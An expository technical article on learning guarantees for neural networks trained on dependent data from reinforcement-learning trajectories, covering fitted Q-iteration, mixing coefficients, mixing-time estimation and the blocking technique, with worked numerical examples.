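# Learning Guarantees for Neural Networks Trained on Dependent Data from Trajectories

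## What a learning guarantee promises, and where it uses independence

A learning guarantee, also called a generalization bound, is a theorem about how well a function fitted to a finite sample will predict data outside that sample. The bound usually shrinks as the sample grows and rises with the richness of the set of functions the fitting procedure can choose from. Most of these theorems assume that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example comes from the same fixed distribution and none carries information about another. The data are not independent when a neural network learns to play a game or steer a robot, because it learns from a record in which each situation depends on the one before.

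### Fitting a value function to a trajectory

The usual model of such a record is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ for the next state, a distribution for the immediate reward, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. Run a policy, write down what happens, and the result is a trajectory $S_0, A_0, R_0, S_1, A_1, R_1, \dots$

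The value function of a policy is the expected discounted sum of future rewards,

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R_t \,\Big|\, S_0=s\Big],$$

and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same sum with the first action fixed at $a$. If no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size, no value exceeds $V_{\max}=R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. With rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, that ceiling is 100.

The Bellman operator $T$ turns one value function into another, by adding the expected immediate reward to the discounted expected value of the next state:

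$$(TQ)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}Q(S',a')\,\big|\,s,a\big].$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the mean reward and $S'$ is the next state. Replacing the maximum with an average over a fixed policy's actions gives the operator for evaluating that policy. The value function $Q^*$ of the best policy is the only function that $T$ leaves unchanged, and applying $T$ to any function multiplies its largest difference from $Q^*$ by at most $\gamma$. Applying $T$ repeatedly would therefore converge to $Q^*$, but this requires knowing $P$ and $r$, and a learner has only recorded transitions.

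Fitted Q-iteration gets around this by regression. It takes the current estimate $Q$, computes for each recorded transition the target

$$Y_i=R_i+\gamma\max_a Q(S_i',a),$$

and fits a network that predicts $Y_i$ from the pair $X_i=(S_i,A_i)$ by least squares. A reward of 1 followed by a state whose best action has estimated value 50 gives the target $1+0.99\cdot 50=50.5$. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning*, used this procedure as a tractable stand-in for the deep Q-network (DQN), the algorithm that learned to play Atari games. For a fixed $Q$, the mean of $Y_i$ given $X_i$ is exactly $(TQ)(X_i)$. One round of fitting is therefore an ordinary regression problem with a true function $f^*=TQ$ and noise $\xi_i=Y_i-f^*(X_i)$.

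### Risk, excess risk and capacity

The risk of a function $f$ is its expected squared error on a fresh pair,

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big].$$

Even $f^*$ has positive risk when the targets are noisy, so theorems usually compare the risk of $f$ with the lowest risk in the class $\mathcal F$ of functions the network can represent. The difference is the excess risk, $R(f)-\min_{g\in\mathcal F}R(g)$. In the well-specified case, where $\mathcal F$ contains $f^*$, the excess risk equals the mean squared distance between $f$ and $f^*$, $\mathbb{E}[(f(X)-f^*(X))^2]$.

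Nobody can compute $R(f)$ from data. What a learner can compute is the average loss on the training set, and the empirical risk minimizer (ERM) is the function that makes this average smallest:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(Y_i-f(X_i)\big)^2 .$$

The covering number $N(\varepsilon,\mathcal F)$ is the smallest number of functions such that every $f\in\mathcal F$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of one of them at every input. It measures how rich the class is. For constant functions with values between $-1$ and $1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, ten functions are enough. For networks the covering number is extremely large, but the bounds involve only its logarithm.

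A typical guarantee is then that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training data, the excess risk of $\hat f$ is at most an explicit expression in $n$, $\log N$ and $\delta$. This bound applies to the exact minimizer. Whether gradient descent finds that minimizer is a separate problem, and Fan and colleagues assume that it does.

### The proof for independent data

Suppose first that $\mathcal F$ is a finite set of $N$ functions, that it contains $f^*$, and that targets and functions never exceed $V$ in size. For each $f$, define the excess loss on one pair,

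$$Z_f=(Y-f(X))^2-(Y-f^*(X))^2 ,$$

whose mean $L_f$ is the excess risk of $f$. Because $\hat f$ minimizes the training loss, the training average of $Z_{\hat f}$ is at most zero. A bad function can win only if its training average falls far below its mean. The proof shows that this is unlikely for every function in the class at once.

It begins with one function, chosen before anyone looks at the data. Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent variables, gives with probability at least $1-e^{-u}$

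$$L_f\le \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n Z_f(X_i,Y_i)+\sqrt{\frac{2\operatorname{Var}(Z_f)\,u}{n}}+\frac{8V^2u}{3n}.$$

But the ERM depends on the data, so a statement about one function fixed in advance does not cover it. Setting $u=\log(N/\delta)$ makes the failure probability for each function $\delta/N$, so by a union bound the probability of failure for any function in the class is at most $\delta$.

Localization then sharpens the result. The excess loss factors as $Z_f=(f^*-f)(2Y-f-f^*)$. From this, *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) derives $\operatorname{Var}(Z_f)\le 16V^2L_f$ in a few lines. Functions close to the truth have excess losses that barely fluctuate, so chance has little room to make them look better than they are. Put this into Bernstein's inequality and drop the training average, which is not positive for $\hat f$. The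 square root is then at most $L_{\hat f}/2+16V^2u/n$, and solving for $L_{\hat f}$ gives

$$L_{\hat f}\le \frac{38\,V^2\log(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

A cruder proof uses only the range of the loss and gives a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. For $V=1$ and $\log(N/\delta)=100$, the localized bound is 0.038 with 100,000 samples and the crude one is about 0.18. With ten million samples, they are 0.00038 and 0.018.

A network class is infinite, so the proof runs the same argument on a finite cover and pays a small price for the rounding. Fan and colleagues also allow a class that misses the truth. With a cover of accuracy $1/n$ their bound for one round of fitting is

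$$\|\hat f-TQ\|_\sigma^2\le 4\,\omega(\mathcal F)+\frac{C\,V_{\max}^2\log N}{n},$$

where $\sigma$ is the distribution of the training inputs, $C$ is a constant, and $\omega(\mathcal F)$ is the worst squared error with which the class can approximate $TQ$ for any $Q$ it contains.

The proof needs independence only in the step for a single function, which uses Bernstein's inequality. The ERM has the lowest training loss on any data set, the union bound holds however the events depend on one another, and the variance bound concerns one pair $(X,Y)$ at a time. Bernstein's inequality no longer applies to data from a trajectory, so it no longer guarantees that an average of $n$ terms fluctuates on the scale $1/\sqrt n$.

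The proof by Fan and colleagues uses independence twice, once for the inputs and once for the noise. To compare the error on the training inputs with the error under $\sigma$, they apply Bernstein's inequality to the sample paired with a fresh copy of it. To control the noise, they hold all the inputs $X_1,\dots,X_n$ fixed and treat the noise terms as independent with mean zero. This second argument fails on a single trajectory, because the input $X_{i+1}$ contains the state $S_{i+1}$, which already fixes the next-value part of the target $Y_i$. If rewards are deterministic, the inputs determine $Y_i$ completely. The noise still has mean zero given everything that happened before it. Noise with this property is called martingale difference noise, and sharper proofs for trajectories use this property.

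### Dependence without drift, and drift without dependence

Fan and colleagues drew fresh independent transitions in every round, arguing that sampling from a buffer of a million stored transitions comes close to this. *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) estimated the dependence between past and future in data from three standard simulated tasks: balancing a pole, crossing a frozen lake and landing a spacecraft. The estimated dependence fell as the time lag grew in all three tasks, though slowly in the pole task, and was far from negligible at short lags. Drawing training batches from the buffer with the paper's own sampler, which takes blocks of consecutive transitions, reduced the dependence but did not eliminate it.

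"Independent and identically distributed" is two assumptions, and either can fail alone. Take a chain with two states, 0 and 1, that switches with probability 0.01 at each step and starts in either state with probability one half. Every sample then has the same distribution, but neighbours agree 99 times in 100. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) writes out what this does to an average. For a stationary sequence $g_0,g_1,\dots$ with mean zero,

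$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac1n\sum_{j}g_j\Big)^2\Big]=\frac1n\Big[\mathbb{E}g_0^2+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Big(1-\frac kn\Big)\mathbb{E}[g_0g_k]\Big].$$

Under independence, every covariance $\mathbb{E}[g_0g_k]$ with $k \ge 1$ is zero. In the two-state chain, the correlation at lag $k$ is $0.98^k$, which makes the bracket about 99 times its independent value. Ten thousand steps therefore estimate the share of time spent in state 1 about as well as 100 independent draws would. In the extreme case, which Ziemann and Tu (2022) use as the end of their scale in *Learning with little mixing*, $X_{t+1}=X_t$ for all $t$, so the whole trajectory is one sample repeated. The variance of an average depends on the covariances of the quantity being averaged, however, not on those of the states. If its values at different times are uncorrelated, the average has the same variance as under independence, however slowly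 the states change. Much of the disagreement over how much dependence weakens a guarantee is about which averages a proof has to control.

In the opposite case, the records are independent but their distribution changes. For example, a website might show each of its unrelated visitors layout A or layout B on a schedule fixed in advance, with A going to 90% of visitors in the first month and 10% in the second. Traffic is equal in both months. Bernstein's inequality still applies because it doesn't require identical distributions, but the training average now approaches the mean over an equal mixture of the two layouts. A model with squared error 0.02 on A and 0.10 on B has error 0.06 on that mixture and 0.092 on the second month's traffic, and more data does not close this gap.

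Most trajectories have both defects. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018) point out in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series* that even a Markov chain with fixed transition probabilities is stationary only if it starts from its equilibrium distribution. If the two-state chain starts in state 0, the probability of finding it in state 1 is 9% after ten steps and 43% after a hundred, and it approaches 50% over time. An agent that changes its policy as it learns causes further drift in the distribution, which may never die out.

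### Four errors a theorem may bound

With i.i.d. data "the error on new data" has one meaning. On a trajectory it has at least four.

The risk under the stationary distribution, which a step of the chain leaves unchanged, is closest to the classical theory. In *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data*, Amorino, Brownlees and Ghosh (2025) evaluate the ERM on a single draw from this distribution, independent of the training data. They acknowledge that an average over future observations has a more attractive interpretation for time series, but find that it leads to essentially the same analysis.

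Ziemann and Tu average over the trajectory's own time steps instead. Their excess risk is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat f(\tilde X_t)-f^*(\tilde X_t)\|^2,$$

where $\tilde X_0,\dots,\tilde X_{T-1}$ is a fresh trajectory with the same law as the training one. This needs no stationary distribution. If the chain starts in equilibrium, it agrees with the stationary risk.

A forecaster cares about the expected loss at the next step given the past, $\mathbb{E}[(Y_{T+1}-f(X_{T+1}))^2\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_T]$, where $Z_t=(X_t,Y_t)$. Kuznetsov and Mohri bound this conditional risk. *Conditional Risk Minimization for Stochastic Processes* (Zimin and Lampert, 2015) motivates it with a self-driving car, whose pedestrian detector has to work in the current conditions, not just on average over all roads and weather. The drawback is that the objective changes over time because, as their later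 *MACRO* (2018) stresses, the conditional distribution differs at every step.

In reinforcement learning, the error often matters under a policy other than the one that generated the data. Fan and colleagues bound the error of each regression under the sampling distribution $\sigma$, but their final theorem concerns the error under a different distribution $\mu$ over states and actions. Moving from $\sigma$ to $\mu$ multiplies the error by a concentrability coefficient, which measures how much more often state-action pairs occur under other policies than in the data.

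One fitted network can score very differently on the four. Suppose the states fall into a near room and a far room. Under the policy that collects the data, the state moves from the near room to the far room with probability 0.001 per step and back with probability 0.019, so in the long run it is in the far room 5% of the time. The fitted network's mean squared distance from the truth is 0.01 in the near room and 1 in the far room.

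| Error measured on | Share of far room | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary distribution | 5% | 0.060 |
| Average over 100 steps, starting in the near room | 2.8% | 0.038 |
| Next step, agent now in the near room | 0.1% | 0.011 |
| Next step, agent now in the far room | 98.1% | 0.98 |
| A policy that spends 90% of its time in the far room | 90% | 0.90 |

One would expect such a network from this data. About nine in ten 100-step trajectories that start in the near room never reach the far room, so they give least squares no data to fit there.

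A longer trajectory would eventually visit both rooms. If the door between them is locked and the agent starts in the far room with probability 5%, the process is still stationary, but a trajectory of any length covers only one room. A network trained in the near room may reach zero conditional risk, but its stationary risk stays at 0.05 if its error in the far room stays at 1. For mixtures of i.i.d. sequences, a related class of processes, Vladimir Pestov proposed judging the fitted function only on the component that produced the sample. Shalizi notes in his annotated bibliography *Statistical Learning Theory with Dependent Data* (2009) that this idea should extend to stationary mixing sequences, whose distant future is nearly independent of their past, because every stationary sequence is a mixture of ergodic sequences, which cannot be split further.

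## Measuring how dependent a trajectory is

To extend the proof for independent data to a trajectory, we need to measure how much the past still reveals about the state $k$ steps later. Theorems use several such measures. We can compute each one for a chain with states $-1$ and $+1$ that switches with probability 0.05 at every step. This chain works like the two-state chain of the previous section but switches five times as often.

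Let $p_k$ be the probability that the chain is in its starting state after $k$ steps. It gets there by staying in that state or by switching back from the other one, so $p_{k+1}=0.95\,p_k+0.05\,(1-p_k)=0.9\,p_k+0.05$. The gap between $p_k$ and $1/2$ therefore shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step, and since $p_0=1$,

$$p_k=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot 0.9^k .$$

In the long run the chain spends half its time in each state. The correlation between $X_0$ and $X_k$ is the probability that they agree minus the probability that they differ, which is $0.9^k$. By the variance formula in the previous section, the average of a long path has 19 times the variance it would have if the steps were independent, so 10,000 steps estimate the mean state about as well as 526 independent draws.

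### The mixing time

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Let $d_x(k)$ be this distance between the chain's distribution $k$ steps after starting in state $x$ and its stationary distribution $\pi$. The mixing time $t_{\text{mix}}$ is the smallest $k$ at which $d_x(k)\le 1/4$ for every starting state $x$. In the example, $d_x(k)=0.5\cdot 0.9^k$ for both states, which is 0.266 at $k=6$ and 0.239 at $k=7$, so the mixing time is 7.

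The threshold $1/4$ is a convention, and the exact choice matters little. If $d_{\max}(k)$ is the largest $d_x(k)$, then $d_{\max}(s+t)\le 2\,d_{\max}(s)\,d_{\max}(t)$, so every further $t_{\text{mix}}$ steps at least halve the distance. This bound guarantees a distance within 0.01 after $7\cdot 7=49$ steps, and the actual number needed is 38.

The definition uses the worst starting state, so a rarely visited state can determine the mixing time. In the two-room example of the previous section, the far room has 5% of the stationary probability. The distance is $0.95\cdot0.98^k$ from the far room and $0.05\cdot0.98^k$ from the near one, and both are below 0.01 after 226 steps. Wolfer and Alquier (2024), in *Optimistic Estimation of Convergence in Markov Chains with the Average-Mixing Time*, advocate averaging the distance over starting states drawn from $\pi$. This average is $0.095\cdot 0.98^k$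 and falls below 0.01 after 112 steps. It doesn't obey the halving rule, as Judd and Esposito (2026) point out in *On the Impossibility of Estimating the Average Mixing Time*, so the threshold has to be given with any average mixing time. With the usual threshold of $1/4$, the average mixing time in the two-room example is zero, because the average distance starts at 0.095.

### The mixing coefficients

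The mixing time applies only to Markov chains. If a recording leaves out part of the state, as a camera image does, earlier frames can carry information that the current one lacks. Mixing coefficients therefore compare the whole past up to time $t$ with the future from time $t+k$ on. For a stationary process, let $A$ range over past events and $B$ over future events:

$$\alpha(k)=\sup_{A,B}\big|P(A\cap B)-P(A)P(B)\big|,$$

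$$\beta(k)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{B}\big|P(B\mid \text{past})-P(B)\big|\Big],$$

$$\phi(k)=\sup_{A,B:\,P(A)>0}\big|P(B\mid A)-P(B)\big|,$$

$$\tau(k)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{h}\big|\mathbb{E}[h(Z_{t+k})\mid\text{past}]-\mathbb{E}[h(Z_{t+k})]\big|\Big].$$

In the last line, $h$ ranges over functions whose outputs differ by no more than the distance between their inputs. A process is $\beta$-mixing if $\beta(k)\to0$, and the other coefficients define mixing in the same way.

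In a stationary Markov chain, the future depends on the past only through the current state, so $\beta(k)$ is the average of the distances $d_x(k)$ over $\pi$, and on a finite chain $\phi(k)$ is their maximum. In the 0.05 chain both states are equally far from equilibrium, so $\beta(k)=\phi(k)=0.5\cdot0.9^k$, while $\alpha(k)=0.25\cdot0.9^k$. The coefficient $\tau(k)$ scales with the distance between the states. It is $0.9^k$ when they are at $-1$ and $+1$, and would be a hundredth of that if they were a hundredth as far apart.

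The mixing coefficients satisfy $2\alpha(k)\le\beta(k)\le\phi(k)$ in general, so $\phi$-mixing implies $\beta$-mixing, which implies $\alpha$-mixing. Halgryn and colleagues, who work on bounded spaces, put $\tau$-mixing at the weak end of the same order. Because $\phi$-mixing is the strongest of these conditions, a theorem that assumes it covers the fewest trajectories.

Even for an ordinary process, $\phi(k)$ and $\beta(k)$ can behave very differently. Take $Z_t=0.5\,Z_{t-1}+\eta_t$ with independent standard normal noise, an autoregressive process that resembles a damped physical system. If it starts at one million, it is still near 1,000 after ten steps, although its stationary standard deviation is only 1.15. For any number of steps, some starts are too far out for the process to get close to its stationary distribution in that time, so $\phi(k)=1$ at every lag and the mixing time is infinite.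 But such starts have almost no probability, and $\beta(k)$, which averages over starts, falls exponentially.

At the other end, let $X_{t+1}=(X_t+\varepsilon_t)/2$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is a fair coin flip with values 0 and 1. Each step shifts the binary digits of $X_t$ one place to the right and puts the coin flip in front. The exact value of $X_{t+k}$ therefore determines every digit of $X_t$, so $\alpha(k)$ stays at $1/4$, its largest possible value. But the distance between two paths with the same coin flips halves at every step, and $\tau(k)=2^{-k}/3$. For a smooth function, such as a network with moderate weights, the dependence decays quickly.

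### How fast dependence decays

Decay is exponential if $\beta(k)\le Ce^{-ck}$ for some positive constants $C$ and $c$, and algebraic if $\beta(k)\le Ck^{-r}$ for some $r>0$. For example, $0.5\cdot 0.9^k$ drops to 0.0001 or less after 81 steps, while $0.5/k$ takes 5,000.

A Markov chain is geometrically ergodic if its distance from equilibrium satisfies $d_x(k)\le f(x)e^{-c(x)k}$ for almost every start $x$, where $f(x)$ and $c(x)$ are positive. If the same rate $c$ works for every start and $f$ has a finite mean under $\pi$, averaging over $\pi$ gives $\beta(k)\le \mathbb{E}_\pi[f]\,e^{-ck}$. *Estimating the Mixing Coefficients of Geometrically Ergodic Markov Processes* (Grünewälder and Khaleghi, 2024) uses a known theorem that $\beta(k)$ still decays exponentially when the rate varies with the start. The autoregressive process is geometrically ergodic. By the halving rule, so is every finite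 chain that can reach each state from every other and has no fixed period, so the practical question for finite chains is how large $c$ is.

Some trajectories never mix:

- A periodic chain that alternates $-1,+1,-1,\dots$ reveals its state at every future time, so $\beta(k)=1/2$ forever.
- A deterministic or nearly deterministic system, such as the digit-shifting process above, can carry its starting point along indefinitely.
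- A process stuck in one of several regions, like the agent behind the locked door in the previous section, keeps that fact forever.

Of these failures, only the stuck process produces wrong averages. The alternating chain's average over any even number of steps is exactly zero, which independent draws cannot guarantee.

### The dependency matrix

A single lag does not describe how dependence adds up over a path of length $T$. For this Ziemann and Tu use a dependency matrix that Samson introduced in 2000. It is a $T\times T$ matrix with ones on the diagonal, zeros below it, and above it

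$$\Gamma_{ij}=\sqrt{2\,\sup_{A}\big\|P(Z_{j},\dots,Z_{T-1}\mid A)-P(Z_{j},\dots,Z_{T-1})\big\|_{\text{TV}}}\,,\qquad i<j,$$

where $A$ ranges over events up to time $i$. The overall dependence is the operator norm $\|\Gamma\|$, the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector. It is 1 for independent data and of order $T$ when $X_{t+1}=X_t$.

For a stationary Markov chain the entry is $\sqrt{2\phi(j-i)}$, which is $0.9^{(j-i)/2}$ in the 0.05 chain. Each row then sums to at most $1/(1-\sqrt{0.9})\approx19.5$, which bounds the norm for any path length. The learning bounds contain the square of the norm, which is at most about 380. The same chain has a mixing time of 7 and a variance factor of 19, so a reader comparing two theorems has to check which of these three quantities each one contains.

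Slower decay makes the norm grow with $T$, and Ziemann and Tu need its square to grow more slowly than $T$. Suppose $\phi(k)$ falls like $k^{-s}$ with $s$ between 0 and 2. The matrix entries fall like $k^{-s/2}$, a row sums to about $T^{1-s/2}$, and the squared norm grows like $T^{2-s}$, so the requirement is $s>1$. Their paper describes a milder requirement, under which decay like $k^{-(1-b)}$ keeps the squared norm to order $T^b$, but this does not follow when the matrix entries are square roots of $\phi(k)$.

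### Estimating the mixing time from one path

All these quantities are properties of the process, but a learner usually sees only one path from it. *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári, 2015) gives the first procedure for computing a confidence interval for $t_{\text{mix}}$ from the path alone. It covers finite reversible chains, in which transitions from $i$ to $j$ are as frequent in the long run as transitions from $j$ to $i$.

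The procedure works through the spectral gap $\gamma_\star$, which is 1 minus the largest absolute value among the transition matrix's eigenvalues other than 1. If $\pi_\star$ is the smallest stationary probability of any state, then

$$\Big(\frac1{\gamma_\star}-1\Big)\ln2\;\le\; t_{\text{mix}}\;\le\;\frac1{\gamma_\star}\ln\frac4{\pi_\star}.$$

The 0.05 chain has eigenvalues 1 and 0.9, so $\gamma_\star=0.1$. The bounds on its mixing time are therefore 6.2 and 20.8, and the true value is 7. The procedure estimates the gap by counting transitions, building a symmetric version of the estimated transition matrix and computing its eigenvalues. Computing the interval requires no prior knowledge of the mixing time, because the error in the estimated transition probabilities out of a state depends only on how often the path visited that state.

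The 2015 analysis needs a path of about $1/(\pi_\star\gamma_\star^3)$ steps, up to constants and logarithms, to estimate the gap within a constant factor. Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017), in an extended paper with the same title, reduce this to $1/(\pi_\star\gamma_\star)$. They apply the estimator to every $a$-th step of the path and double $a$ until the estimated gap of the thinned chain is large, because a large gap is easier to estimate with small relative error. The two formulas give 2,000 and 20 steps for the two-state chain that switches with probability 0.05, and 250 billion and 10,000 steps for one that switches with probability 0.0001.

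Reversibility is a serious restriction, because a robot that walks forward does not walk backward equally often. Without reversibility the matrix is not symmetric, and the interval from the general perturbation theorem narrows only like $n^{-1/(2d)}$ for $d$ states. With ten states, halving its width takes about a million times as much data.

Hsu and colleagues prove that for some nearly uniform chains with $d$ states, any estimator needs at least about $d\log d/\gamma_\star$ steps, because it cannot distinguish two chains that differ only in how they leave one state until the path reaches that state.

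Estimating the average mixing time, the lag where $\beta$ crosses a threshold $\xi$, also takes data. Wolfer and Alquier showed that for uniformly ergodic chains, whose worst-case mixing time is finite, a path of order $t_{\text{mix}}/(\xi\epsilon)^2$ times a measure of how many pairs of states matter is enough to estimate it within relative tolerance $\epsilon$. For the 0.05 chain with $\xi=0.05$ and $\epsilon=0.2$, the first factor alone is 70,000 steps.

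Judd and Esposito prove that the scaling with $t_{\text{mix}}$, $\xi$ and $\epsilon$ is unavoidable. Their chain is a register of $k$ signs that drops its oldest sign at each step and appends a new one, which equals the dropped sign with probability $(1+a)/2$. Before lag $k$, part of the original register remains, so $\beta$ stays above $1/2$. At lag $k$ every sign is new and depends only weakly on the one it replaced, which makes $\beta(k)$ about $a\sqrt k$. Changing $\beta(k)$ by $\xi\epsilon$ therefore changes $a$ by only about $\xi\epsilon/\sqrt k$. Each transition shows one coin flip with bias $a$, and detecting a change of that size takes about $k/(\xi\epsilon)^2$ flips. The constant in the theorem is about $10^{-17}$, so the theorem establishes how the required trajectory length scales but gives no usable minimum. A different construction shows that the required length also depends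 on the number of state pairs, but this is shown only for $\xi=1/20$ and tolerances below about one in a million.

The register also shows that extrapolating $\beta$ from short lags can fail. With $k=50$, $\beta$ is still above 0.999 at lag 40 but can be below $1/4$ at lag 50, so a curve fitted to the first 40 lags would miss the drop.

### Estimating the mixing coefficients from one path

Many generalization bounds contain $\beta(k)$, but McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011) write in *Estimating β-mixing coefficients* that knowledge of it is "never available". Their estimator compares a histogram of pairs of observations $k$ steps apart with the histogram expected if the two observations in each pair were independent. It estimates $\beta(k)$ as half the total absolute difference between the two histograms. For processes with longer memory, it uses blocks of consecutive observations instead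 of single ones.

In their fuller account, *Estimating beta-mixing coefficients via histograms* (2011), McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish simulated a two-state chain with $\beta(k)=\frac49\cdot 2^{-k}$. With 1,000 steps, the estimates were good up to lag 5 and too high beyond it. An estimate built from absolute differences cannot be negative, so sampling noise pushes it above a true value near zero. With 100,000 steps, the bias disappeared over the lags they plotted.

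The same noise limits how small a $\beta$ can be estimated in the 0.05 chain. At long lags the estimated correlation has a variance of about $9.5/n$, so with 1,000 steps the estimate of $\beta$ averages about 0.04 even at lag 50, where the true value is 0.0026. Blocking, the technique of the next section, adds the number of blocks times $\beta$ to the failure probability, so it may need a $\beta$ as small as 0.00001. Reducing the noise to that level would take about 15 billion steps. In practice one has to measure $\beta$ at short lags and assume a form for it at longer ones.

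Dependence is harder to estimate when states are continuous or high-dimensional. For the autoregressive process with coefficient 0.5, McDonald and colleagues used up to a million steps and still called accurate estimation difficult. They also analysed 19,288 days of recession indicators for six countries, where the joint histogram has $2^{240}$ cells with 20 days of memory. Their theorem nevertheless gives an error of nearly $1/\sqrt n$ for Markov processes of any dimension. Grünewälder and Khaleghi could not verify this rate and think it highly unlikely, because density estimates converge more slowly in higher dimensions even with independent data.

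Their own guarantee for a chain on $|\mathcal X|$ states is an expected error of order

$$\frac{|\mathcal X|^2}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{\log n}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\gamma$ is a lower bound on the exponential decay rate that the user must supply. For the 0.05 chain the true rate is 0.105. Leaving out the constant, the expression is 3.5 at 10,000 steps, which is useless for a quantity that never exceeds 1, and 0.07 at 100 million. The estimator itself does far better than that on this chain. The dependence on $\gamma$ is the deeper problem, since a user who could vouch for a decay rate would already have much of what the estimate is for.

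The coefficients $\phi(k)$ are hard to estimate because the supremum may come from a past event that rarely occurs in the observed path. Yao (2026), in *Strongly Consistent Estimation of the Extended ℓ1-Sum of φ-Mixing Coefficients*, constructs an estimator for every stationary ergodic process that converges to $\sum_k\phi(k)$ when the sum is finite and diverges when it is infinite, as it is for the autoregressive process. The estimator ignores events below a frequency cutoff and lowers the cutoff as the path grows. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and none is possible over so broad a class, so the estimate has no error bar at any finite path length.

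### A path that looks well mixed and is not

Suppose the 0.05 chain has a second coordinate, a region A or B, that changes with probability 1/10,000 per step regardless of the sign. A path of 10,000 steps stays in its starting region with probability $0.9999^{9999}\approx 0.37$. If it does, the recorded signs behave exactly like the original chain, and every estimator gives a mixing time near 7, although the true mixing time is 3,466. At lag 100, the estimated decay curve gives $\beta$ as 0.00001, but the true value is 0.49.

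A bound that divides the sample size by a mixing time of 7 would treat the path as about 1,400 independent samples, when the correct number is below three. For prediction over the next 100 steps, 7 is still the right value because the agent has only a 1% probability of leaving its region in that time, but it is badly wrong for the stationary risk.

A more careful analysis of the same path cannot fix this, because a path that stays in A has the same distribution as a path from a chain without B. Hsu and colleagues use this argument in a proof about two-state chains, where a path of 250 steps can miss a state of stationary probability about 0.001 with probability at least 3/4. Their confidence interval remains valid in the two-region example if the user lists all four combinations of sign and region in advance, but it becomes too wide to be informative because the unvisited states have no counts.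 No such list is available when a network's inputs are images or joint angles.

Hsu and colleagues note that the mixing time can be tested efficiently if an experimenter can start the chain in any chosen state, which many simulators allow. If the experimenter splits the 10,000 steps into 20 paths of 500 and picks each path's starting region by a fair coin flip, the chance that all 20 start in the same region is about two in a million. If all 20 paths instead start from the same place, the chance of never seeing the other region is still 37%.

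## Cutting a trajectory into nearly independent blocks

If two stretches of a trajectory lie $k$ steps apart, $\beta(k)$ measures how far they are from independent. Blocking exploits this by discarding the steps in between. The idea goes back to Bernstein, and Yu (1994), in *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences*, made it a standard tool of learning theory. For a stationary path of $n=2a\mu$ steps the procedure is:

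1. Cut the path into $2\mu$ consecutive blocks of $a$ steps.
2. Keep the first block, the third, the fifth and so on. This leaves $\mu$ blocks with gaps of $a$ steps between them.
3. Replace the kept blocks by independent ones, each with the same distribution as $a$ consecutive steps of the path. This changes the probability of any event by at most $(\mu-1)\beta(a)$.
4. Treat the average loss over each block as one observation, and apply the theory for independent data to the $\mu$ observations.

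### Replacing the blocks one at a time

Step 3 is Yu's lemma. Let $P$ be the true joint distribution of the kept blocks $B_1,\dots,B_\mu$, and let $\tilde P$ be the distribution under which they are independent with the same marginals. We first replace the last block, $B_\mu$, with an independent copy. The conditional distribution of $B_\mu$ given the earlier blocks is within $\beta(a)$ of the copy's distribution in total variation, on average over the earlier blocks, because a gap of $a$ steps separates $B_\mu$ from $B_{\mu-1}$. The replacement therefore changes the probability of any event by at most $\beta(a)$.

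Now swap $B_{\mu-1}$. The copy that stands in for $B_\mu$ is independent of everything else, so we can average over it first, and the same argument gives another $\beta(a)$ at most. After $\mu-1$ swaps only $B_1$ is original, and it is independent of all the copies. Adding up the changes gives

$$\big|P(E)-\tilde P(E)\big|\le(\mu-1)\,\beta(a)$$

for every event $E$ that depends only on the kept blocks.

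The event $E$ can involve all the blocks and the whole function class at once. For example, $E$ can be the event that some function in the class has a training average far below its risk. The error from treating the blocks as independent therefore enters only once, however rich the class is, whereas a union bound adds a term for every function.

Blocking needs $\beta$ rather than the smaller coefficient $\alpha$ because whether $E$ occurs may depend on $B_\mu$ in a different way for each set of earlier blocks. The definition of $\beta$ allows for this by taking the worst future event separately for each past, whereas $\alpha$ uses one future event for all pasts.

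### Choosing the block length

Longer blocks lower the bound $(\mu-1)\beta(a)$ on the error from treating the blocks as independent, but fewer of them fit into the path. Take the two-state chain with switching probability 0.05, for which $\beta(k)=0.5\cdot0.9^k$, and suppose that we have 10,000 steps and accept a bound of at most 0.05. The shortest block length that meets this limit is $a=64$. It leaves $\mu=78$ blocks and gives a bound of $77\cdot0.00059=0.045$.

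Consider one predictor, fixed before anyone looks at the data, with losses between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of independent variables, bounds how far its risk can exceed its average loss on the blocks. Outside an event of probability 0.05 the excess is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/0.05)}{2\mu}}=\sqrt{\frac{3.0}{156}}\approx0.14 .$$

With 10,000 independent samples it would be 0.012. The table repeats the calculation for a longer path and for the slower decay $\beta(k)=0.5/k$.

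| Decay of dependence | Steps | Block length | Blocks kept | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5\cdot0.9^k$ | 10,000 | 64 | 78 | 0.14 |
| $0.5\cdot0.9^k$ | 1,000,000 | 103 | 4,854 | 0.018 |
| $0.5/k$ | 10,000 | 218 | 22 | 0.26 |
| $0.5/k$ | 1,000,000 | 2,230 | 224 | 0.082 |

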